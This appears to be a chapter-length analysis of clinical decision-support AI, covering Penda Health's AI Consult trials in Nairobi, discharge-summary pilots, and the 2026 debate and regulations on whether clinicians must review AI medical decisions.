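| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

The warning in the last row protects physicians from errors best, but it makes their decisions worse on average because they doubt correct advice too often. It would help on average only if the model were wrong in more than about 20% of cases. A hospital might still want the warning if the errors it prevents are much more dangerous than the ones it causes.

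Qazi and colleagues plan to release the participants' data when a journal publishes the trial. Other researchers could then calculate $F$ and $U$ separately and check whether physicians trusted wrong advice more when the light was orange or green.

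## A decision-support system in Nairobi primary care

In the trials described so far, most clinicians judged a model's advice on written cases. Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model with real patients. The clinician first assesses the patient and decides what to do, and the model then checks for mistakes. The system, called AI Consult, runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that Penda instructs through prompts and has not fine-tuned.

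### How AI Consult works

Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. They diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no senior colleague to ask. During a visit, the clinical officer types the patient's symptoms, vital signs, test orders, diagnosis and prescriptions into an electronic record.

In the first version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get GPT-4o's comments on their notes. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Clinicians often didn't click the button when a case seemed familiar.

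Clinicians referred uncertain cases to the model, rather than the reverse, so a clinician who was confident but wrong had no reason to consult it. Obong'o and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives that do not depend on clinicians asking for advice.

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Each time the clinician finishes a key part of the record and moves on, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

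| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A check mark |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. The colours here show the severity of a possible problem in the clinician's notes, whereas the traffic light in Qazi and colleagues' trial showed three models' confidence in a recommendation.

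### How safe was the first version?

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. A panel of trained Kenyan physicians compared the clinician's original notes, GPT-4o's first response and the final notes. The physicians judged that 83% of GPT-4o's responses fully addressed the clinical issues and another 14% mostly did.

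Fifty responses, or 3.4%, contained hallucinations. In one, GPT-4o interpreted "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In another, it flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Potentially harmful recommendations were more common than hallucinations. The physicians found them in 115 responses (7.8%), including 37 that raised major safety concerns. The most frequent problems were recommending unsuitable drugs and omitting an important possible diagnosis. A response can contain no invented facts and still recommend the wrong drug, so a low hallucination rate does not establish that a system is safe.

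In 62% of visits, clinicians made no changes in response to the advice. The next table shows what happened when the advice could have made the patient safer or less safe.

| Advice and response | Visits |
|---|---|
| The clinician used the advice to reduce a risk in the original plan | 118 |
| The clinician kept a risky plan despite helpful advice | 362 |
| Harmful advice appeared in the final notes | 67 |
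| The clinician did not act on harmful advice | 48 |

Clinicians therefore adopted harmful advice, at least in part, in 58% of cases, but used helpful advice to reduce a risk in only 25% (118 of 480). Agweyu and colleagues give the second figure as 22%, apparently because they divide by all 547 visits whose original notes raised a safety concern. Their abstract also describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118 visits, but their results section reports that clinicians removed the risk in 67 and only reduced it in 51.

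The difference between these percentages may partly reflect clinicians' reluctance to change their plans, rather than a preference for bad advice. Following helpful advice about a risky plan requires changing it, while following harmful advice may require no change. When the researchers re-examined the cases with major concerns, they found that most involved omissions, such as the system endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the notes. A clinician who ignored such a response would still end up with the harmful plan.

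Such endorsements also show that a model given the clinician's plan can agree with the error it is supposed to catch. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial similarly copied physicians' diagnoses.

Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the advice, but only one physician rated most of the visits, and there was no comparison group. Some clinicians might have corrected their plans without AI Consult.

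Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 randomly selected cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none would be

$$0.922^{99} \approx 0.0003$$

so luck is an unlikely explanation. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, although the audit may also have covered a different mix of prompts. If only major concerns count, at 2.5% of responses, the chance of finding none rises to about 8%.

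### Getting clinicians to act on alerts

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda designed the second version and persuaded clinicians to use it. Penda first considered running the model only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable reversing it. Penda also added the green check mark because clinicians were waiting to see whether an alert would appear.

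In early tests, missing details in the patient's history triggered so many red alerts that Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

Penda measured use by the share of visits "left in red", in which GPT-4o's last assessment of at least one part of the visit was still red. The software also ran for a comparison group of clinicians who could not see its alerts. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were having little effect.

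Penda made the system faster, appointed clinicians at each site to help their colleagues, coached clinicians individually, and showed them how their rates ranked against their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

The reduction in errors was also larger after the first month. Clinicians with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the first month and 12.7% fewer in the next seven weeks. For diagnostic errors, the reduction grew from 6.4% to 16.0%. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, but Penda had also improved the software, and clinicians had more practice. The margins of error for the two periods overlap as well, so the study cannot show how much the coaching contributed.

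Penda's measure could also encourage the wrong behaviour. A clinician can clear a red alert by improving the treatment, writing a fuller note or following bad advice. Towards the end of the study, at least a tenth of the clinicians with access had no visits that ended with a red alert, which is a good result only if the alerts they cleared were correct.

### Error rates with and without AI Consult

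Korom and colleagues' study ran from January to April 2025 in 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. The final groups had 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups' visits add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. The paper reports the relative reduction in errors and the number of visits needed to prevent one error, which together give approximate error rates. AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits, a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. This was 16.0% of the error rate without it, so that rate was $5.5/0.160$, or about 35%.

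| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) |

Even among visits with AI Consult, the physician raters found a treatment error in about half. The exact rates are uncertain because two raters of the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The difference between the groups is more reliable because the raters did not know which group a visit came from.

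However, the physicians could judge only what the clinicians wrote, and AI Consult encouraged longer notes. By the end of the study, the median note had 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without. Some of the improvement in history-taking may come from clinicians recording questions they would have asked anyway. Fuller notes are less likely to explain the improvement in treatment, because clinicians with AI Consult also prescribed fewer unsuitable drugs.

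Ratings of the notes by GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that a model may give higher ratings to notes that clinicians wrote with a model's feedback. The physicians' estimate is therefore safer to rely on.

The study also shows how well the colours separated good decisions from bad ones. This table gives the share of visits with an error, by GPT-4o's final colour for that part of the visit:

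| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

The colours helped somewhat to distinguish correct diagnoses and treatment plans from incorrect ones, but did not help with the choice of tests. Physicians found an error in one in five diagnoses and one in three treatment plans whose final colour was green. A clinician who takes the check mark as approval could miss these errors, although the study did not test whether the marks made clinicians less careful.

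Patients did about equally well in both groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

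Penda reviewed twelve safety reports and found none in which AI Consult's advice caused harm. One patient died in each group. The patient in the AI Consult group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, for whom the system produced several red alerts. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because the alerts were not reliably visible at that early stage. The system failed to suggest a safer alternative in three other cases, including one in which a clinician used a drug unsuitable for early pregnancy.

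OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the 108 physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. Several authors work for OpenAI or Penda. Hiding the groups from the raters limits how much these interests could have affected the ratings, but not how much they could have affected the choice of analyses or the interpretation.

### A trial of patient outcomes

A trial sponsored by PATH, a global health organisation, tested whether patients benefited from the second version of AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolling 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics from April to July 2025.

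The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Independent physicians decided which cases counted as failures without knowing which group the clinician was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% *lower* with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

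The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If failure is more common at some clinics regardless of who treats the patient, the raw comparison is unfair. But the result is still weak evidence of a benefit, because it changed direction after adjustment and could be due to chance.

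The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They estimate that AI Consult prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 failures prevented to one extra failure caused. None of the 33 serious adverse events appeared to result from the system, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

A reduction in clinicians' errors could have little effect on treatment failure. In Korom and colleagues' study, physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet about 96% of the patients who answered the follow-up call felt better within eight days. Many of the errors must therefore have had little effect on short-term recovery, so the system could do little to improve it.

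The control group may also have benefited from earlier use of AI Consult. Clinicians had been able to use the first version since 2024, and Korom and colleagues' study of the second version ended four days before the trial began. In that study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access, which suggests that they had learned to avoid some mistakes, or at least to avoid triggering some alerts. Any lasting habits would have reduced the difference between the trial's groups.

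Weak adherence may be another reason for the small effect. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 safe and appropriate, 40 neutral and 42 unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 decisions clinically unjustified. Unlike the earlier study, the trial did not add incentives to use the system, so it better shows what happens when a clinic installs such a system without intensive coaching.

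### The clinician decides first

AI Consult reviews the clinician's decisions, so an error it misses is usually one the clinician would have made anyway, whereas an error missed by a clinician reviewing a model's decisions is one the model introduced. AI Consult adds errors only if it leads the clinician to abandon a correct decision or to be less careful.

The formula for errors left after referral and review also works with the roles reversed. Suppose clinicians make 400 wrong decisions and 600 right ones. The model flags 60% of the wrong decisions and 20% of the right ones. Clinicians then correct a quarter of the flagged errors and spoil 5% of the flagged right decisions:

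$$400 - (240 \times 0.25) + (120 \times 0.05) = 346$$

Coaching that doubles the share of errors corrected, from a quarter to half, would lower the total to 286. If it also doubled the share of correct decisions spoiled, the total would be 292. Encouraging clinicians to follow alerts is worthwhile in this example because the model flags twice as many wrong decisions as right ones. The benefit would be smaller with a less accurate model or with clinicians who make fewer errors.

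A clinician who decides first also forms an independent opinion before seeing any wrong advice, unlike the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. Harmful advice still reached the final notes in 67 visits, so this protection is only partial.

The arrangement does not save the clinician any work. In Korom and colleagues' study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, but in the later trial the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Hospitals that want a model to save time usually have it write the first draft, which makes the clinician the reviewer again.

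### When the users report the errors

Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a ten-week pilot in which 11 physicians received AI drafts of discharge summaries each morning. These summaries tell a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. The physicians could use, edit or ignore the drafts, and they used AI text for 219 of 384 discharges.

The same physicians found omissions in 25 of 100 draft summaries, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They rated 88 of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. Independent reviewers later decided that this draft posed no risk.

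Physicians can report only the errors they notice. If a draft omits an important test result and the physician doesn't remember it, the physician will rate the draft as safe and may send it unchanged. In the September 2026 study described earlier, junior clinicians found only 15.8% of hallucinations. At that rate, the two hallucinations reported at Stanford would imply a total of about 13. The Stanford physicians knew their own patients and probably noticed a larger share, but measuring how many they missed would require other reviewers to compare the drafts with the full records.

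Physicians also rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use. The feedback may therefore underrepresent drafts that physicians rejected because of serious errors.

The physicians thought each draft saved them more than ten minutes, but computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at best. Time saved is easier to judge than whether a summary contains an unnoticed error. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, described physicians' overall quality ratings as a noisy signal for factual errors.

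*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reported less favourable results. Reviewers compared AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco and rated the AI summaries' potential for harm as low, but more than twice that of the physicians' summaries.

Counting edits is no substitute for such a review, as the NYU Langone pilot suggested. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, which appears to be the pilot's full report, nevertheless takes the lighter editing of the AI-written text (31.5%, compared with 44.8% for physician-written text) as a sign that the AI summaries were better.

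In Nairobi, too, users rated the system much more favourably than outside physicians did. Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the responses they rated from the first version of AI Consult, while Agweyu and colleagues' panel judged 7.8% of its responses potentially harmful. Clinicians rated fewer than a third of the responses, and a thumbs-up is not a safety assessment, but a clinic relying on these ratings would have had little warning of the potentially harmful advice.

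## The dispute over requiring a clinician to review AI decisions

At Penda, a clinician has the final say on every diagnosis and prescription. In 2026, physicians, bioethicists and investors publicly debated whether medicine should always require this.

### Three positions

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and three co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They write that once AI alone is consistently better at a task, adding a physician to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work on its own by 2030.

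The article is an opinion piece, and two of its authors stand to profit if its prediction comes true. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI and has invested in Curai Health, an online primary care company that uses AI. His son Neal Khosla is Curai's chief executive. According to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests do not make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to check which studies the authors chose and how they interpreted them.

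*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) raises a different objection, arguing that clinician review shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and can't see how the system works. In the paper's example, an endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid by ultrasound sees a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Rejecting it means extra documentation and explanation, and the clinician may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. The paper concludes that patients can't rely on clinician review as a failsafe. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls this kind of oversight symbolic.

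The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, defends their authority. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool and call for physician oversight wherever AI affects patient care. Under its August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), physicians are responsible for weighing evidence, uncertainty and each patient's goals. The AMA accepts there that technology will take over some tasks, but the framework includes no data on how well physicians supervise AI. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, also objected that many of the studies behind the *JAMA* article were simulations rather than blinded experiments.

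The dispute soon reached the US government. Landi (2026), in *RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash*, reports that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Kennedy's proposal is weaker than Emanuel's because a patient who gets a second opinion from AI still has a doctor.

### The 106 experiments

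The broadest evidence for the *JAMA* argument is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. It pools 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the more accurate of the two, but worse than AI alone when AI was more accurate. In an experiment with photographs of birds, people were right 81% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Emanuel and colleagues expect the second pattern in medicine.

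Most of the 106 experiments were not medical. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that at least 20 were. All 106 were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few could have tested language models like those clinicians use now. Most of the tasks involved choosing an answer, such as classifying an image or making a forecast. The combination of humans and AI did better on tasks that involved creating something, but there were far fewer of these.

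The pattern also comes from comparing different experiments, and nobody randomly assigned a better or worse AI to the same task. People may outperform AI on tasks where they notice things it misses, and working together should also help most on those tasks. Improving the AI on one of them would not necessarily make the person a hindrance.

A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics. This supports the claim that physicians often add little, but it doesn't show that they do harm.

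Emanuel and colleagues are inconsistent about old evidence. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that they dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But the 106 experiments they rely on are at least as old. They could fairly reply that people's habits of trusting and overriding machines change more slowly than the machines do, but later trials suggest that the results also depend on how people and AI work together.

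### The trial of 50 physicians

In the best-known medical example, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians in internal, family and emergency medicine had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as conventional resources. The trial scored diagnostic reasoning, as Qazi and colleagues' trials did.

| Condition | Median score |
|---|---|
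| Physicians with conventional resources | 74% |
| Physicians who could also use GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

In the trial's statistical analysis, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians working without it, with a 95% interval from 2 to 30 points. This suggests that the physicians who had access to GPT-4 failed to benefit from its better diagnostic performance, but they were not reviewing its answers. They chose whether to consult it and what to ask, whereas the researchers testing GPT-4 alone gave it the whole case with a prepared prompt. A physician who asked only about a drug interaction might never have seen GPT-4's diagnosis.

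Inexperience probably contributed too. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in such studies had never used advanced generative AI.

The later trial by Everett and colleagues used the same cases but required physicians to work with the AI's analysis. These physicians scored only 2 to 5 points below the AI alone, so most of the 16-point loss in the earlier trial was avoidable.

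Both trials used versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. A newer model might widen the gap if it is more accurate, or narrow it if it is more persuasive. Neither trial planted errors in the AI's advice, so neither measured how well physicians catch them. When Qazi and colleagues did plant errors, physicians often missed them.

### When review does more harm than good

Emanuel made a simpler version of the argument in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026). He told Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who overrules it is more likely to introduce an error than to correct one.

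The earlier condition for review to reduce errors shows when this is true. For a clinician who checks every output of a system with accuracy $a$, it becomes

$$d < \frac{(1-a)\,c}{a}$$

where $c$ is again the share of wrong answers corrected and $d$ the share of right answers spoiled.

The table gives this limit for a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors, the rate of the careful reviewer in the earlier referral example.

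| AI accuracy | Errors per 10,000 answers | Errors corrected | Right answers the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2,000 | 1,200 | 15% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 99% | 100 | 60 | 0.6% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 6 | 0.06% |

A reviewer who wrongly overrules 5% of the AI's correct answers is useful when the AI is 90% accurate and harmful when it is 99% accurate. The argument's arithmetic therefore holds if the reviewer's habits don't change as the AI improves, but they might. A clinician who learns that a system is nearly always right will probably overrule it less often, which lowers $d$ but also $c$.

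Emanuel and colleagues blame algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on the subject find it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion raises $d$. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, lowers $c$. The same clinician can show both, rejecting good advice in a familiar case and accepting bad advice in an unfamiliar one.

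A hospital could also require two clinicians to reject an answer before anyone changes it. Suppose each clinician alone corrects 60% of errors and makes 5% of right answers wrong. If they judge independently, the pair would correct 36% of errors and make 0.25% of right answers wrong. With a model that is 99% accurate, a single reviewer would correct 60 errors per 10,000 answers and introduce 495, while the pair would correct 36 and introduce about 25. Real clinicians share training and blind spots, so the benefit would be smaller. Still, a bad result for one kind of review does not rule out every other kind.

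The formula also counts all errors equally, although a hospital might accept ten unnecessary blood tests to prevent one missed heart attack.

### Is AI alone already better?

The argument applies only where AI alone outperforms physicians. The first three rows of the next table come from studies that Emanuel and colleagues cite, as reported in *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (epocrates, Medical Economics and Physicians Practice, 2026). The last row comes from a 2026 study in *Science*, as described in *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* (Hindustan Times).

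| System and task | Cases | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, appropriate treatment | 159 simulated patients | 90% | 37% |
| ChatGPT o3, right diagnosis ranked first | 377 complex cases | 60% | 15.9% (302 of the cases) |
| Cedars-Sinai's system, optimal treatment | 461 real patients | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, exact or very close diagnosis | 76 emergency patients | 67% | 55% and 50% |

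AI led in every row, but by much less in the last two, which used ordinary patients' records. Test conditions can also favour the AI. In another study that the *JAMA* article cites, a Microsoft system was correct about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

A patient's record is easier to interpret than the patient, because somebody has already asked the questions and written down what matters. In Narang (2026), Adam Rodman says the *Science* study validates the models' diagnostic performance on real clinical data but does not show that using them improves care. Emergency doctors often need to decide which patients to see first or admit, and can do so before they have an exact diagnosis.

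AI may be weakest early in a case. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 general-purpose models on 29 published cases, with information added in stages. The models named the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Listing possible diagnoses is one of the five tasks at which Emanuel and colleagues consider AI equal or superior. The test does not settle the question, because medical students marked the answers and stricter marking would produce more failures.

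One cited study, a 2023 randomised trial, did let AI manage real patients. A voice-based AI adjusted insulin for people with type 2 diabetes, who reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This is good evidence for using AI on a narrow task with a clear target, though the AI's advantage may have come from checking on patients more often rather than from better judgement.

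Whyte's objection to simulations is justified, and Emanuel accepts that AI needs more testing in real care. But the objection also applies to most of the evidence about clinician review, including the trials in which physicians followed wrong advice. It is a reason to be less certain about both remedies, not evidence that physician oversight works.

Even good studies of real care may measure the wrong thing. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that hospitals have often improved a measurable step of care without making patients healthier. He cites the Nairobi trial, in which AI Consult had no clear effect on treatment failure. His warning is fair, but the trial tested clinicians with AI, so it cannot show what AI alone would have done.

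### What the rules require

Toro-Tobon and colleagues write that US and European bodies and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. But the official texts vary, and some do not require anyone to approve individual outputs.

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

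The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. Developers must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of this tendency. A warning in a manual or a training course might satisfy this wording, but training did not stop physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial from following wrong advice.

The Act does not require a clinician to approve each output. Article 14 requires this kind of approval only for remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

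Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 article that lists four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. Articles 14 and 26 of the Act cover knowledge, authority and intervention, and Article 26 also requires hospitals to give overseers the support they need. Neither article mentions time, so a hospital could appoint a trained doctor with full authority to overrule the system but give that doctor 200 outputs to check in an hour.

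The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A general-purpose chatbot that a doctor consults informally may fall outside both groups.

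#### US medical boards

In the United States, state medical boards license and discipline physicians. Their national body, the Federation of State Medical Boards, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in April 2024. Under this policy, a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Physicians should be ready to explain why they followed the advice and document their reasons when they depart from it. The policy is guidance for the boards and is not law.

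Toro-Tobon and colleagues criticise a similar arrangement. In their thyroid example, a clinician who overrules the tool has to write a justification, while a clinician who accepts the flag can write one later if asked. The difference in effort is small, but a busy clinician faces it many times a day, and it always favours accepting the advice.

#### US device rules

Under a 2016 US law, software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software does not analyse medical images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. The guidance recommends that developers explain the software's purpose,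 inputs, methods and validation in plain language.

The FDA can regulate software as a device if it fails any of the conditions, though the software is still legal. Software that meets them all is exempt because a clinician could check its output, whether or not anyone does. If clinicians rarely check, the rule exempts software from regulation because of a safeguard that is mostly missing.

Language models make the condition harder to apply. A model can give clear reasons for its recommendation, but those reasons are also generated text and may not be what produced the recommendation. In the dermatology study described earlier, GPT-4V wrote persuasive explanations for another system's wrong diagnoses. A clinician can review such an explanation carefully without learning the basis for the recommendation.

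#### Care without a clinician

Malpractice and payment rules mostly assume a clinician is involved. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* notes that under malpractice law, physicians are generally expected to exercise independent judgement when they use AI. According to epocrates, payment systems have no category for care delivered without a clinician. Emanuel argues that these gaps also prevent the real-world tests his critics ask for, because a hospital has little reason to run a trial if nobody knows who would be liable for an error.

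Some regulators are looking for alternatives to clinician review. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the FDA, in a discussion paper, considered assessing generative AI devices in much the same way as physicians. Utah is piloting autonomous prescribing. Axios' *Future of Health Care* describes a proposal by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel to license autonomous clinical AI the way states license doctors. Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is one of the *JAMA* article's critics, so people can support licensing without agreeing that AI will do better alone.

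### What review provides besides catching errors

A clinician who catches few errors may still be useful. Whyte made this argument in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Medical Republic. He conceded that Emanuel "may be right about the tasks" but denied that medicine is only a set of tasks.

Another benefit of clinician review is accountability. A patient harmed by a bad decision can ask a physician to explain it, complain to a licensing board or sue. The board can also stop the physician from practising. Accountability doesn't require the physician to have been the best person to find the error, but it does require them to have had a real chance to find it. If a physician must review 200 outputs an hour, holding them responsible gives the patient someone to blame but doesn't make care safer.

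Physicians want the authority that comes with this responsibility. In a survey by Sermo, a network for physicians, 99% said that physicians should have the final say over AI-assisted recommendations, according to EMARKETER. The law could divide liability differently, for example by making developers pay for errors that a reasonable reviewer would miss while keeping physicians liable for ignoring obvious ones. This would address part of Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint and give developers a stronger reason to prevent confident errors.

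Consent is another benefit. Two patients with the same slow-growing cancer may reasonably choose differently, one surgery and the other regular checks. The right choice depends on which risks each patient is willing to take, so a test with one correct answer per case cannot measure whether the decision was right. Prescribing according to guidelines, another of the five tasks in the *JAMA* article, does not help a patient who understands the treatment and does not want it. The AMA's framework therefore makes shared decision-making one of the physician's lasting responsibilities.

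This argument supports having a physician talk with the patient, but it does not require the physician to check the diagnosis. A hospital could let AI choose among possible diagnoses and have a clinician discuss the options with the patient. It is also uncertain whether patients will always prefer a person for this discussion. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Wachter expects patients to keep valuing what physicians offer beyond diagnosis and treatment, but acknowledges that reasonable people disagree about how long that will last.

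Clinicians may also know things missing from the record. In The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question*, a physician named Schwamm says that a chatbot can work only with the data it receives about a patient. A doctor who has treated someone for ten years may notice that she is walking more slowly or that she plays down her pain. This is the strongest reason to expect a clinician and AI together to outperform AI alone, because the clinician adds information as well as checking the AI's reasoning.

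Schwamm also says that a chatbot cannot extract this information itself, but that is now only partly true. Physicians rated AMIE favourably in 97% of cases for drawing out simulated patients' complaints, compared with 50% for human doctors. But those patients were actors or scripts that could answer clearly. TecnoAndroid describes a February 2026 study in *Nature* in which most people could not communicate with language models well enough to benefit from the models' knowledge.

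Clinician review helps most when the clinician knows the patient. A remote reviewer who has never met the patient works from the same record as the AI and has less time to read it.

### What review costs

Review takes more time per error as AI improves. If each check takes $t$ minutes, the AI is wrong on a share $e$ of outputs, and the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of those errors, the average time spent for each error corrected is

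$$\frac{t}{e\,c}$$

If each check takes two minutes and the reviewer corrects 60% of errors, correcting one error takes an average of 33 minutes of review when the AI is wrong 10% of the time. It takes about five and a half hours at an error rate of 1%, and about 56 hours at 0.1%. Clinicians could use that time to treat patients who are waiting for care. Review may still be right when an error could kill someone, but it is hard to justify for routine advice that a patient could easily correct later.

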